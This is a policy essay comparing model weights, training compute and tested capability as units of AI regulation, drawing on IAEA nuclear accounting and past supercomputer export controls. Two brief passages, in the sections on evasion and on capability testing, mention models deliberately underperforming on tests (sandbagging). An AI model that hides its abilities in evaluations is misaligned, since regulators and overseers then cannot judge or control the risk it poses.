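# Regulating AI hazard by model weights, by compute or by demonstrated capability

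## The three units and how to judge them

Governments and companies that want to limit the danger from artificial intelligence (AI) have based their rules on three different things. Some rules apply to the model weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained model. Some apply to compute, the computing power used to produce that file. Others apply to capability, which is what tests show the model can do, for example in hacking or in helping someone make a biological weapon. The thing a rule applies to is its unit of regulation. People who broadly agree about the danger still disagree about which unit to use.

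Ideally, a regulator would measure danger directly. Aviation regulators come close by setting an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, based on long records and well-understood ways for an aircraft to fail. This comparison comes from *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers. AI, by contrast, has little accident history, and its worst failures may take forms nobody has seen yet. Estimates of AI risk therefore rely on modelling and expert judgement, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, call them the ideal measure but a highly immature one.

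So the regulator settles for a proxy, something measurable that tends to rise and fall with the danger. Laws often do this. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of US banks, which the Federal Reserve scrutinizes more closely once they hold $250 billion in assets. A bank's size is an imperfect guide to how recklessly it is run, but anyone can look up its assets.

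### How a model is made

The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), describes how AI models are trained. BIS is the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls on dual-use goods, those with both civilian and military or harmful uses. Developers first design an architecture, an arrangement of mathematical operations, and write it as code. The program produces nonsense until they train it. To do that, they feed in enormous amounts of data while an algorithm checks the outputs and keeps adjusting the weights, the numbers that set how heavily each operation counts. For a language model, the data is text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the basic task is to predict the next token repeatedly. Specialised chips do the arithmetic, with thousands running at once for a large model.

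That long run of prediction is called pre-training. In a shorter stage called post-training, developers then tune the model to follow instructions and improve particular skills such as coding. When they finish, the weights stop changing, and the developers have them in a file. Anyone with the file, suitable chips and the code to run it can ask the model questions and get answers.

The three units sit at different points along this line. Compute is an input that the developer uses during training. The weights are an object that exists from the first day of training but is worth little until near the end. Capability is an output that shows only when somebody runs the model, and it depends on more than the weights. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the same model does reliably better on many tasks when it has more time to work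 on a question. Counts of training compute leave out inference compute, which is the computation a trained model uses as it runs.

### Counting training compute

The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models*, an explainer from a US think tank, compares compute to the number of times the beads move on an abacus. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used in training, which people easily confuse with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which is rated at 312 trillion FLOP per second and would perform about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

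Nobody has to count the operations one by one. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of training data, estimates the compute behind a range of published models with the standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters (for practical purposes, the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Predicting the token takes about 2, one multiplication and one addition, and working back through the model to find how each weight should change takes about 4 more.

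Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model makes a convenient example, because the company published the figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta pre-trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure. For OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the formula gives 3.15 × 10^23, while *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports 3.14 × 10^23.

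An inspector could also work out roughly the right total from the number of chips, their working speed and the dates of the run, without seeing the model. Meta used up to 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and in the main configuration each did about 400 trillion useful operations per second. At that rate the run would take about 67 days without interruption. Meta's chips ran at about 41% of their theoretical maximum speed, so an inspector who used the maximum would get nearly two and a half times the right total.

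In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only part of the network, and *UberWeb* counts only the active parameters as N. Such a model can therefore take less compute to train than one with a smaller file. Deciding what counts as training is harder. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because later tuning usually added only about 1% when they wrote. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported industry estimates of 10 to 20% for post-training, and many observers expected the share to grow. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether to count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or the compute lost when a run fails and restarts. The arithmetic is easy once these questions are answered, but legislatures could answer them differently.

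### A file and a test

Llama's 405 billion weights take up about 810 gigabytes at two bytes per number, a common format, and fit on an ordinary external drive. Whoever has a copy has the product of the whole training run without paying for it. Architectures are often public or fairly easy to reconstruct, so the weights are the part worth stealing. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that companies can divert chips through foreign subsidiaries but must still physically move them, while stolen weights "can be copied and sent anywhere in the world instantaneously". Some developers release open-weight models, such as Llama 3.1, whose weights anyone can download. Developers of closed-weight models keep the weights on machines they control and let customers send the model questions.

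Capability has no natural unit like the FLOP or the file. Someone has to devise a capability evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do. The test may be a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with a score, or red-teaming, in which experts probe the model more freely for a particular ability. Someone then has to choose the result at which a model counts as too capable, known as the capability threshold. The Frontier Model Forum's example of a threshold is the ability to give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen.

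A capability test result shows what the testers managed to get out of the model, which may be less than the model can do. Getting a model to show its full ability, known as elicitation, takes skill, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the answers a great deal. A good score is therefore fairly strong evidence that a model has an ability, while a poor score is much weaker evidence that the ability is missing.

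### What a rule measures and what it restricts

A rule needs a trigger, which the regulator measures to decide whether the rule applies, and a controlled item, which the rule restricts once it applies. The two can differ, as in the January 2025 BIS rule, where training compute was the trigger and model weights were the controlled item. The rule added an export-control category for model weights, and the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explained that the category covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

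Each unit can play either part:

| Unit | As a trigger | As a controlled item |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The rule applies to anyone who holds, exports or publishes the file | The rule limits where the file may go and how its holder must guard it |
| Compute | The rule applies above a set amount of training compute | The rule limits who may buy chips, or how large a training run may be |
| Capability | The rule applies once a model reaches a set level in a test | The rule requires the developer to block an ability, or to limit who can use it |

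Weights alone are an awkward trigger for regulation because nobody can yet tell how dangerous a model is by inspecting them. A rule about weights usually has to use a compute figure or a test score to specify which weights it covers.

Many arguments over "the right unit" fail to distinguish the trigger from the controlled item. For example, one person might say that compute is a crude guide to danger, and another might reply that chips are bulky objects that governments can count at a border. Both may be right, because the first person is objecting to compute as a trigger and the second is defending chips as a controlled item.

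Ball and Ramakrishnan's main worry about capability is similar. If finding a dangerous ability brings a developer under the law, the developer has a reason not to look. This is an objection to using capability as the trigger. It is much weaker if the developer is already under the law for another reason and is then legally required to run the tests, although a developer could still test half-heartedly. Heim and Koessler propose roughly this sequence, with compute as an easy first filter and capability tests to decide which protections a model needs.

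The trigger can be something other than the three units. Ball and Ramakrishnan would use a property of the company, such as spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. The EU's Digital Services Act singles out online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users.

### Five questions to ask of each unit

The first question is when anyone can measure the unit, because a rule cannot govern what has already happened. A developer chooses N and D in advance and needs a compute estimate for the budget anyway, so it knows before training whether it will cross a threshold. It cannot test capabilities until it has a model. It can test partly trained versions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan think that abilities are hardest to determine during training and may not even be settled then. Bommasani and colleagues argue that it makes little sense to demand careful handling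 of training data from a developer who learns only after release that the rule covers its model.

*Who can do the measuring, and with how much error?* The sources disagree. Heim and Koessler favour compute because a cloud provider can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or design. Bommasani and colleagues observe that outsiders can rerun a capability test to confirm a result, whereas checking compute may mean monitoring the developer's machines. Heim and Koessler seem to have in mind an outsider who runs the data centre, and Bommasani and colleagues one who has access to the finished model. If no outsider does the measuring, the rule may do very little. Bommasani and colleagues cite an earlier AI policy in New York as a warning about letting companies decide whether a rule covers them.

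One way to judge the units is by how hard they are to evade. With a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under a threshold also gets a weaker model, which partly defeats the purpose of evading it. It is easier to undercount the compute, for example by leaving artificial data out of the total. Test scores may be even easier to manipulate. A company can pick lenient tests, or train a model to do badly on the known ones while keeping the ability. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A single successful theft may be enough to defeat a control on weights.

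*How often does the rule miss danger or catch the harmless?* A false negative is a dangerous model that the rule misses, and a false positive is a harmless model that it catches. The terms also apply to tests, where a false negative is an ability the model has but the testers miss.

Every proxy produces both kinds of error, and a long chain of proxies produces more. In Heim and Koessler's chain for compute, more compute goes with lower loss (the model's error in predicting text), lower loss with more capability, and more capability with more risk, though each link is imperfect. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8 and their errors were independent, compute would correlate with risk at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. These numbers are invented, but adding imperfect links generally weakens the correlation. Capability is fewer steps from risk, but it doesn't measure risk directly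 either, since harm also depends on who wants to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. The Institute for Law & AI adds in *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* that nested proxies drift easily from their purpose, and it cites Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

Fixed compute thresholds go out of date as hardware and algorithms improve. In 2024 Heim and Koessler put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, and they cite a finding that the computation a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years. At that pace, the same run would cost about $7 million after seven years, and a threshold meant for a few giant companies would cover many smaller ones. Meanwhile, better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute, so models as capable as those the threshold once covered start to fall below it. A fixed threshold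 can therefore produce both false positives and false negatives, and it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. Capability tests also go out of date, because old benchmarks stop distinguishing between models as the models improve.

Lawmakers can let a regulator revise the threshold, or they can write one that adjusts automatically. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold set at a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. The Center for Data Innovation notes that EU law defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models of the day. Such a threshold keeps pace with the leading models, but it can also let a model drop out of coverage because others have overtaken it, even if the model is as dangerous as before.

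## Nuclear material accounting

Many proposals for international control of AI take the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as their model. The IAEA checks that countries with civilian nuclear industries are not secretly using their uranium or plutonium to make weapons. Its inspections and accounting, known as nuclear safeguards, covered 190 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which proposes a way to pause AI training worldwide, ranks these safeguards among the strongest precedents for enforceable AI rules.

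Nuclear material accounting regulates an object, the nuclear material itself, which both triggers the rules and is what they control. Inspectors count, weigh and sample a country's uranium and plutonium and compare the results with its records, rather than trying to judge how skilled its bomb designers are.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspection. The template for their inspection agreements is the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. The agreements cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, apart from mining and ore processing. They aim for "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and for deterrence through the risk of early detection. Inspectors may request only the minimum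 information they need, must protect industrial secrets and must avoid hampering the nuclear industry. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states open only selected facilities to inspection. India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, accept inspection only of particular items.

### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA has since put numbers on "significant" and "timely". A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in processing. The time limit depends on how long it would take to turn the material into metal bomb parts. Plutonium already separated from used fuel is nearly ready. Ordinary reactor fuel would take much longer, because it contains only about 4% uranium-235, and uranium counts as highly enriched only from 20%.

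The quantities and conversion times below come from the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* of 2022, and the detection goals from the IAEA's 2001 edition.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to convert to bomb parts | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as oxide | One month |
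| Plutonium still in used fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20% | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”* says it is a mistake to describe a significant quantity as the minimum needed for a bomb, as people often do. The Natural Resources Defense Council, a US environmental group, has argued that the IAEA's figures are about eight times too high, so that 1 kg of plutonium might be enough. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* lays out the argument with a table showing how the amount needed varies with the size of the explosion and the skill of the builder. The IAEA therefore chose its figures from a range of physically possible amounts.

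### Balancing the books

The accounting works like a shop's annual stocktake. A plant's operator divides the plant into material balance areas, zones where staff can measure everything that enters and leaves. Staff record each receipt and shipment, and the operator uses these records to calculate the book inventory, the amount of nuclear material that should be in the area.

The operator takes a physical inventory, usually once a year. Workers clear the material out of the equipment as far as they can and measure all of it. IAEA inspectors come at the same time or soon afterwards to check the operator's list. They count and weigh containers, measure the radiation coming from them, and send samples to the IAEA's own laboratories.

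The gap between the books and the stock is the material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts the year with 200 kg of plutonium, receives 1,000 kg and ships 950 kg. It should have 250 kg left. If staff find 247 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg.

Whether 3 kg is alarming depends on the form of the material. Inspectors can count material that comes as separate items, such as the sealed bundles of rods that go into a reactor, so the MUF should be zero. Any other figure means something is wrong, even if it is only a clerical error. Powders and liquids have to be weighed and sampled, which always involves some error, and powder also collects in pipes, filters and corners. Some MUF is therefore normal for these materials, and it can be negative when staff find more than the books show.

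With seals and cameras, inspectors don't have to measure everything again on each visit. After checking a container, an inspector can close it with a seal that nobody can open without leaving a trace. Some seals are loops of wire with unique markings, and others have battery-powered electronics that log every opening. Cameras record what happens while the inspectors are away. If a seal is broken, the inspectors measure the contents again, because a broken seal doesn't prove a theft.

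A government that wanted to cheat could falsify its records, replace fuel with dummies, or borrow material from another site for the inspection. At a plant that handles powders and liquids, it could also take so little that the loss looks like measurement error, which the IAEA calls "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for). At a large plant, measurement error can be big enough to hide the loss of a great deal of plutonium.

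### Measurement error at large plants

A reprocessing plant dissolves used reactor fuel and extracts the plutonium. Johnson (2009), in *The Safeguards at Reprocessing Plants under a Fissile Material (Cutoff) Treaty*, worked through the figures for the Rokkasho plant in Japan, where she had led the IAEA's nuclear safeguards project. Rokkasho's design capacity is 800 tonnes of fuel a year. About 1% of that is plutonium, or 8,000 kg. If the measurements are uncertain by 1%, the error is:

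8,000 kg × 0.01 = 80 kg

That is ten significant quantities. The IAEA expects 1% for this type of plant, so the figure is not a sign of careless work.

The 1% is a standard deviation. If the errors follow the usual bell curve, about a third of perfectly honest years would end with a MUF of more than 80 kg in one direction or the other. The inspectors therefore need an alarm level high enough that they are not constantly accusing honest operators. The IAEA usually accepts false alarms no more than 5% of the time, which puts the alarm at 1.645 standard deviations:

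1.645 × 80 kg ≈ 132 kg

A theft of exactly 132 kg would still go undetected half the time, because random error is as likely to shrink the MUF as to enlarge it. For a 95% chance of detection, the loss has to be twice as large, about 263 kg. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, give 246 kg, or more than 30 significant quantities, for a plant of this size at the same detection and false-alarm rates. With an error of 80 kg, the theft of a single significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, compared with 5% when nobody has taken anything. To detect that theft 95% of the time, the plant would need to reduce its error to about 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the year's plutonium.

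Calculating the material balance more often would help. In one week the plant handles about 150 kg, and 1% of that is only 1.5 kg, so the sudden loss of 8 kg would stand out. But a physical inventory of a large plant takes about a week. Operators can instead use instruments to estimate the contents of tanks and pipes while the plant is running. One such system at Rokkasho had an uncertainty of 6%. A thief could also take the 8 kg gradually over a year, at about 150 grams a week.

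Kuperman and colleagues think this record is bad enough that countries should not build or expand such plants until the accounting meets its goals. An expert group advising the IAEA had recommended a 90 to 95% chance of detecting the loss of one significant quantity. The IAEA acknowledged it could not achieve this and adopted a looser target based on what existing instruments could detect.

One of their cases is Iran, which did not fully cooperate with the IAEA, but most come from countries that did. In 2005 the operator of THORP, a British reprocessing plant, found that a leaking pipe had released a solution containing about 190 kg of plutonium. The loss showed up in the material accounts before the plant's leak detectors caught it, but about eight months after the leak began. The European inspectors responsible for the plant, who also had a one-month goal, missed it too. At a fuel plant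 in Tokai, Japan, plutonium powder had been sticking to the equipment since the plant opened in 1988, and by 1994 the MUF had reached about 69 kg. Measurements of the stuck powder were uncertain by about 15%, or roughly 10 kg, so the IAEA could not rule out the theft of enough plutonium for a bomb. The operator spent $100 million on cleaning and new equipment, and did not get the MUF below 10 kg until late 1996.

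None of this is evidence of theft. The THORP plutonium was still inside the plant, and Tokai's operator recovered most of what was missing. But for months or years, the accounts alone could not have ruled out a theft. The IAEA promises "credible" rather than absolute assurance, and backs up the accounts with seals, cameras and visits. Johnson wanted more of these measures, many of them during random, short-notice inspections. Kuperman and colleagues reply that cameras and seals cannot cover the tangle of pipes, valves and pumps in a reprocessing plant. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about how much the other measures can make up for the limits of the accounts.

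### Iraq and the search for undeclared sites

The worst known failure of nuclear safeguards occurred in Iraq and had little to do with measurement error. Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA, and inspectors visited its declared research sites. After the 1991 Gulf War, the world learned that Iraq had also been running an extensive secret weapons programme. Part of it was close to the inspected sites, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995). A material balance covers only recorded material, so the accounts for the declared sites could have been perfect without revealing the secret programme.

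The 1972 template gave the IAEA the right to ensure that safeguards covered all of a country's nuclear material, but the IAEA later explained that in practice the system concentrated on what states declared. Baker (2023) writes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite the inspections, and that this drove policymakers to strengthen the system greatly.

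The IAEA began the reform in 1993 so that it could check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct. It could take some of the new measures under its existing powers, but others required states' further consent. In May 1997 its board approved a model for an extra agreement, the Additional Protocol. A country that accepts the protocol has to tell the IAEA about much more than its nuclear material, including its uranium mines and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors also get wider access to look for undeclared activity.

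Inspectors wipe a piece of very clean cotton over equipment or a wall, and a laboratory checks it for particles of uranium or plutonium a few thousandths of a millimetre across. These particles can show what workers handled in the building in the past. Inspectors often need a reason to visit a building first, and Baker notes that they rely partly on tips from national intelligence agencies, which have satellites and spies.

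According to Baker, the system with the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure, while the older one repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. In each of those cases, the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a weapon. This is encouraging but fairly thin evidence, because only a few serious attempts at cheating are known and a successful one might still be undetected. The protocol is also voluntary, and in 2012 the IAEA reported that it could verify Iran's declared material but could not give credible assurance that Iran had no undeclared material, partly because Iran was not applying the protocol.

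Nuclear material still has to be counted even though inspectors now also look for hidden sites. Once the IAEA concludes that a country has no undeclared material, it may inspect some of that country's declared plants less. Kuperman and colleagues criticize this reduction because it assumes that the IAEA can find every secret facility. Lyman (2005) had already warned in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* that alarm over undeclared sites was drawing attention away from the large amounts of plutonium passing through commercial plants.

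### Chips as the counted material

Compute fits the nuclear model best of the three units for AI, because it comes from physical chips. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, argues that chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear goods. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies, while each dual-use good that nuclear exporters control has 6 to 59 manufacturers worldwide.

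Chips are also easier to count than plutonium in a reprocessing plant. They are separate items to which an inspector can attach serial numbers, so counting them avoids the 1% measurement error found at Rokkasho. The MUF for a data centre should therefore be zero, and any shortfall would mean that chips are actually missing.

Chips are reusable, so training a forbidden model does not reduce the number in a data centre, whereas diverting plutonium to a bomb reduces the civilian stock. The chips that could train Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model in about 67 days would, at the same speed, pass 10^26 FLOP after about 177 days, with no change in the inventory. A count of chips gives an upper limit on how much computation a data centre could have done, but inspectors need some record of use to learn what it actually did. Some draft agreements would therefore cap training runs as well as register chips.

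Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms that governments might use for this. The mechanisms a treaty would need most, including meters built into chips to count their operations, are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that developing such mechanisms would take 18 months to four years, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them. EU law, the 2023 US order and the UK's voluntary scheme have all relied on figures that developers report, with no independent technical check. The IAEA also starts with operators' reports, but then takes its own measurements.

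A secret data centre would create the same problem as Iraq's secret sites. Large data centres use a lot of electricity and give off heat, which infrared cameras can pick up from a distance. Checking for these signs is roughly equivalent to using the cotton wipes, but less specific. A particle of highly enriched uranium has few innocent explanations, but power use alone, as Ansari points out, does not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

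A significant quantity of chips would also be hard to define. The IAEA's figures for nuclear material were the same in 2022 as in 2001, because the physics of a bomb had not changed. The compute needed for a given AI ability falls as training methods improve, so a stock of chips that was harmless when the limit was set could become dangerous without growing. Half as many chips can also, in principle, do the same training run in twice the time, whereas waiting cannot make up for a shortage of plutonium.

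### Weights and the missing balance

The accounting breaks down completely for model weights. Suppose a company holds one copy of a valuable model, and a thief copies the file. The company had one copy at the start of the year, recorded no receipts or shipments, and has one copy at the end:

MUF = 1 + 0 − 0 − 1 = 0

Nuclear material accounting detects theft by checking whether any material is missing, which works because stealing plutonium leaves less of it behind. Copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so no stocktake can reveal the theft, however precise or frequent it is.

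The copying is also quick. A file of one terabyte contains 8 × 10^12 bits. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, which is common in offices, it takes:

8 × 10^12 bits ÷ 10^9 bits per second = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours

Llama's 810 gigabytes would take about 1.8 hours to transfer. The IAEA's one-month detection goal for separated plutonium makes sense because a thief needs days or weeks to turn the material into metal parts and must then assemble a bomb, so other governments may have time to react. Someone who steals weights can start using them as soon as the transfer ends if they have suitable chips and the code. Detecting the theft a month later would be far too late, and nobody could confirm that the thief had deleted every copy.

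The seals and cameras used in nuclear safeguards have a closer equivalent for model weights than the material balance does. A company can log who opens the weight file and limit how much data leaves the building. At 10 megabits per second, transferring a one-terabyte file would take more than nine days, long enough for someone to notice. These controls are useful, but nuclear safeguards use seals and cameras only to supplement material accounts, and weights would have no such accounts.

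### Capability has almost no parallel

Nuclear safeguards restrict the material used to make weapons and do not involve testing the weapons themselves. Countries under full inspection are not allowed any nuclear weapons, so inspectors never have to decide whether a particular bomb is too powerful. The sensors that monitor nuclear test bans do detect explosions, but mainly to establish that a test took place. The closest parallel to regulating AI by demonstrated capability is probably the Threshold Test Ban Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union, which limited the power of test explosions but not of the weapons the two countries could own.

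An AI regulator would be in a different position, because it would have to let companies build and sell most models while stopping a few. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" therefore tend to include capability testing, which has no counterpart in the IAEA's work. The agency Belfield proposes would begin by evaluating the capabilities of the most advanced models. One of Baker's sample treaty rules would stop a training run once the model reached a set level of hacking ability on an agreed benchmark. The nuclear record offers almost no guidance on whether such tests would work. A model might deliberately score below its ability, a problem that inspectors do not face when they weigh plutonium.

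### The argument over the analogy

Critics of the comparison mostly start from these differences, especially that software, unlike uranium, is intangible. Belfield responds by limiting the claim to chips and very large training runs, where the concentrated supply chain makes the comparison attractive. He acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if better algorithms, or training spread over many small sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

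Baker also limits the case to large-scale training on specialised chips. Politically, he expects companies and governments to fear that inspectors might steal their secrets, as the nuclear industry did. Kuperman and colleagues describe how Brazil hid large parts of an enrichment plant from IAEA inspectors behind walls and coverings in 2004, before the two sides reached an agreement. Yet nearly all countries disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker estimates that direct inspection costs for large AI data centres would be similar to or lower than those that states already accept for nuclear safeguards. He concludes that the main foreseeable difficulties could be reduced to a level that governments have managed before, provided that engineers first develop secure and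 affordable ways to check what chips have done. That is a large condition, since Ansari found three years later that the necessary tools were still immature. Baker also conceded in 2023 that states would probably accept less cost and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, because they cared less about the danger.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, defends the comparison in another way, finding that authors use it for several purposes that do not depend on the two technologies being alike. Learning that a successful nuclear policy would probably fail for AI is itself useful. This is a good reason to study the IAEA, but it does not support copying it.

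Baker observes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all grew out of weaker ones, and recommends that governments start with an incomplete system for AI and close its gaps later. The IAEA's gap stayed open for 25 years, from the 1972 template to the 1997 Additional Protocol, and governments closed it only after Iraq had come close to building a bomb. An AI agency might have less time. Ansari warns that chip manufacturing may not stay concentrated in a few companies for much longer than it would take to develop and install the meters.

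## Export controls on supercomputers, encryption and intrusion software

Unlike the material that nuclear inspectors work with, computer technology does not stay the same for decades. Governments have tried to control its spread since the 1940s, mostly through export licences. Three of these controls correspond roughly to regulating AI by compute, by model weights and by capability. Limits on supercomputers were based on an input, computing speed. Limits on encryption applied to an object, software that anyone could copy. A later control on hacking tools applied to a function, what the software can do.

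### How export licensing works

A dual-use export control usually requires a company to get a licence before it sends certain goods, software or technical knowledge to certain countries, rather than banning the export outright. The US Commerce Department publishes a list of controlled items, many with a technical limit. An exporter finds its product on the list, then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. Sometimes a licence exception lets the exporter ship without applying. Otherwise it applies for a licence, and Commerce consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy before deciding.

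Officials can attach conditions to a licence, such as where the buyer must keep a computer, and can visit later to check. Emailing a controlled file abroad counts as an export, as does explaining controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States. The main law is now the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) cites it in explaining the current limits on advanced chips.

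A control by one country achieves little if another country sells the same thing. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, whose members could block each other's sales. CoCom closed in 1994, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is looser. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) explains that members agree on common lists, but each government makes its own licensing decisions and nobody can overrule them.

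### Supercomputers and the MTOPS limit

In 1984 the United States and Japan, the two main suppliers, agreed to coordinate their supercomputer exports. At first they kept a list of the ten or so fastest machines. In 1991 they replaced the list with a performance threshold of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

MTOPS stands for millions of theoretical operations per second. It is a speed, unlike training compute, which is a total. For a single processing unit the basic formula is:

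Score = R × (1/3 + W/96)

R is the number of operations per second, in millions, and W is the word length, or the number of bits in each number the processor handles. A 64-bit operation counts in full and a 16-bit operation counts as half. Further rules combine the scores of several processors. An Intel 386, a common personal computer chip of the late 1980s, scores about 6.

The speed rating was convenient because officials could calculate it from hardware specifications without running any software. But it left out memory and gave little weight to how fast the processors exchanged data. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study for the US government, cites a NASA trial in which just over half of a set of test programs were too big to run on any of the workstations, a limit that no speed rating would have revealed.

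In January 1996 the US government sorted countries into four tiers for computer exports. Western Europe and Japan, in tier 1, needed no licences. Tier 2 covered much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Eastern Europe, with a limit of 10,000 MTOPS. Tier 3 contained 50 countries, including China, Russia, India and Israel. Civilian buyers there could import computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence, and military buyers up to 2,000. The government prohibited almost all sales to tier 4, which included Iran, Iraq and Libya.

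The government then kept raising the limits. The table shows how the limits that mattered most for China and Russia changed. Its figures come from Goodman and colleagues, McLoughlin and Fergusson, and *Export Controls* (2000) and other reports by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Two of the original rules, *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) and a 2002 rule, confirm the limits of 28,000 and 190,000. Both came from the Bureau of Export Administration, as BIS was then called.

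| Date | Limit | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 195 MTOPS | US–Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 MTOPS | Revised definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 MTOPS | Civilian buyers in tier 3 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |
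| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS | All buyers in tier 3 |
| February 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops | All buyers in tier 3, under a new measure |

Some rows give the date of an announcement and others the date of a rule, and a few of the changes took effect months later. The increase from 195 to 190,000 is about 970-fold. In August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor scored between 3,000 and 4,000 on its own, roughly half the 1996 limit for civilian buyers in tier 3. By 2004, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson, most new desktop computers scored between 6,000 and 12,000, so many office machines would have needed a licence under the 1996 rules.

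### When a limit can work

Goodman and colleagues wanted a way to set the limit that did not depend on who had lobbied hardest. They argued that computer export controls make sense only if some important military work needs high-performance computers, some hostile countries are able to do that work, and the computers have features that let governments control them.

These conditions give a lower and an upper bound. The lower bound is the speed of the best computer that governments cannot keep out of a hostile country's hands, whether because shops sell it everywhere or because the country makes its own. The upper bound is the lowest speed needed for the dangerous work still out of reach. A workable limit has to fit between the two:

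uncontrollable level < limit < level that dangerous applications need

The uncontrollable level of computing speed rises as better computers reach the mass market, and better algorithms reduce the speed needed for a given task. Once the uncontrollable level exceeds the speed a task needs, no choice of limit can keep that task out of reach. A limit can still restrict new applications that need more speed than the uncontrollable level.

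To find the lower bound, the researchers looked at a computer's power, size and price, how easily a buyer could upgrade it, how many units its maker had sold and through whom. They assumed that exports of a computer would become impossible to control about two years after its launch. This method put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS in mid-1995. They expected it to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and exceed 16,000 before the end of the decade.

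For the upper bound, they asked US military scientists and engineers for the smallest machine that would do their work. One group of applications, including acoustic sensor development and some radar processing, started at about 7,000 MTOPS. Another, including military weather forecasting, started at about 10,000. A narrow gap between the bounds remained in 1995, but many applications already fell below the lower one. Many weapons development tasks needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, as did enough of nuclear weapon design that the researchers no longer considered it a legitimate reason for the controls.

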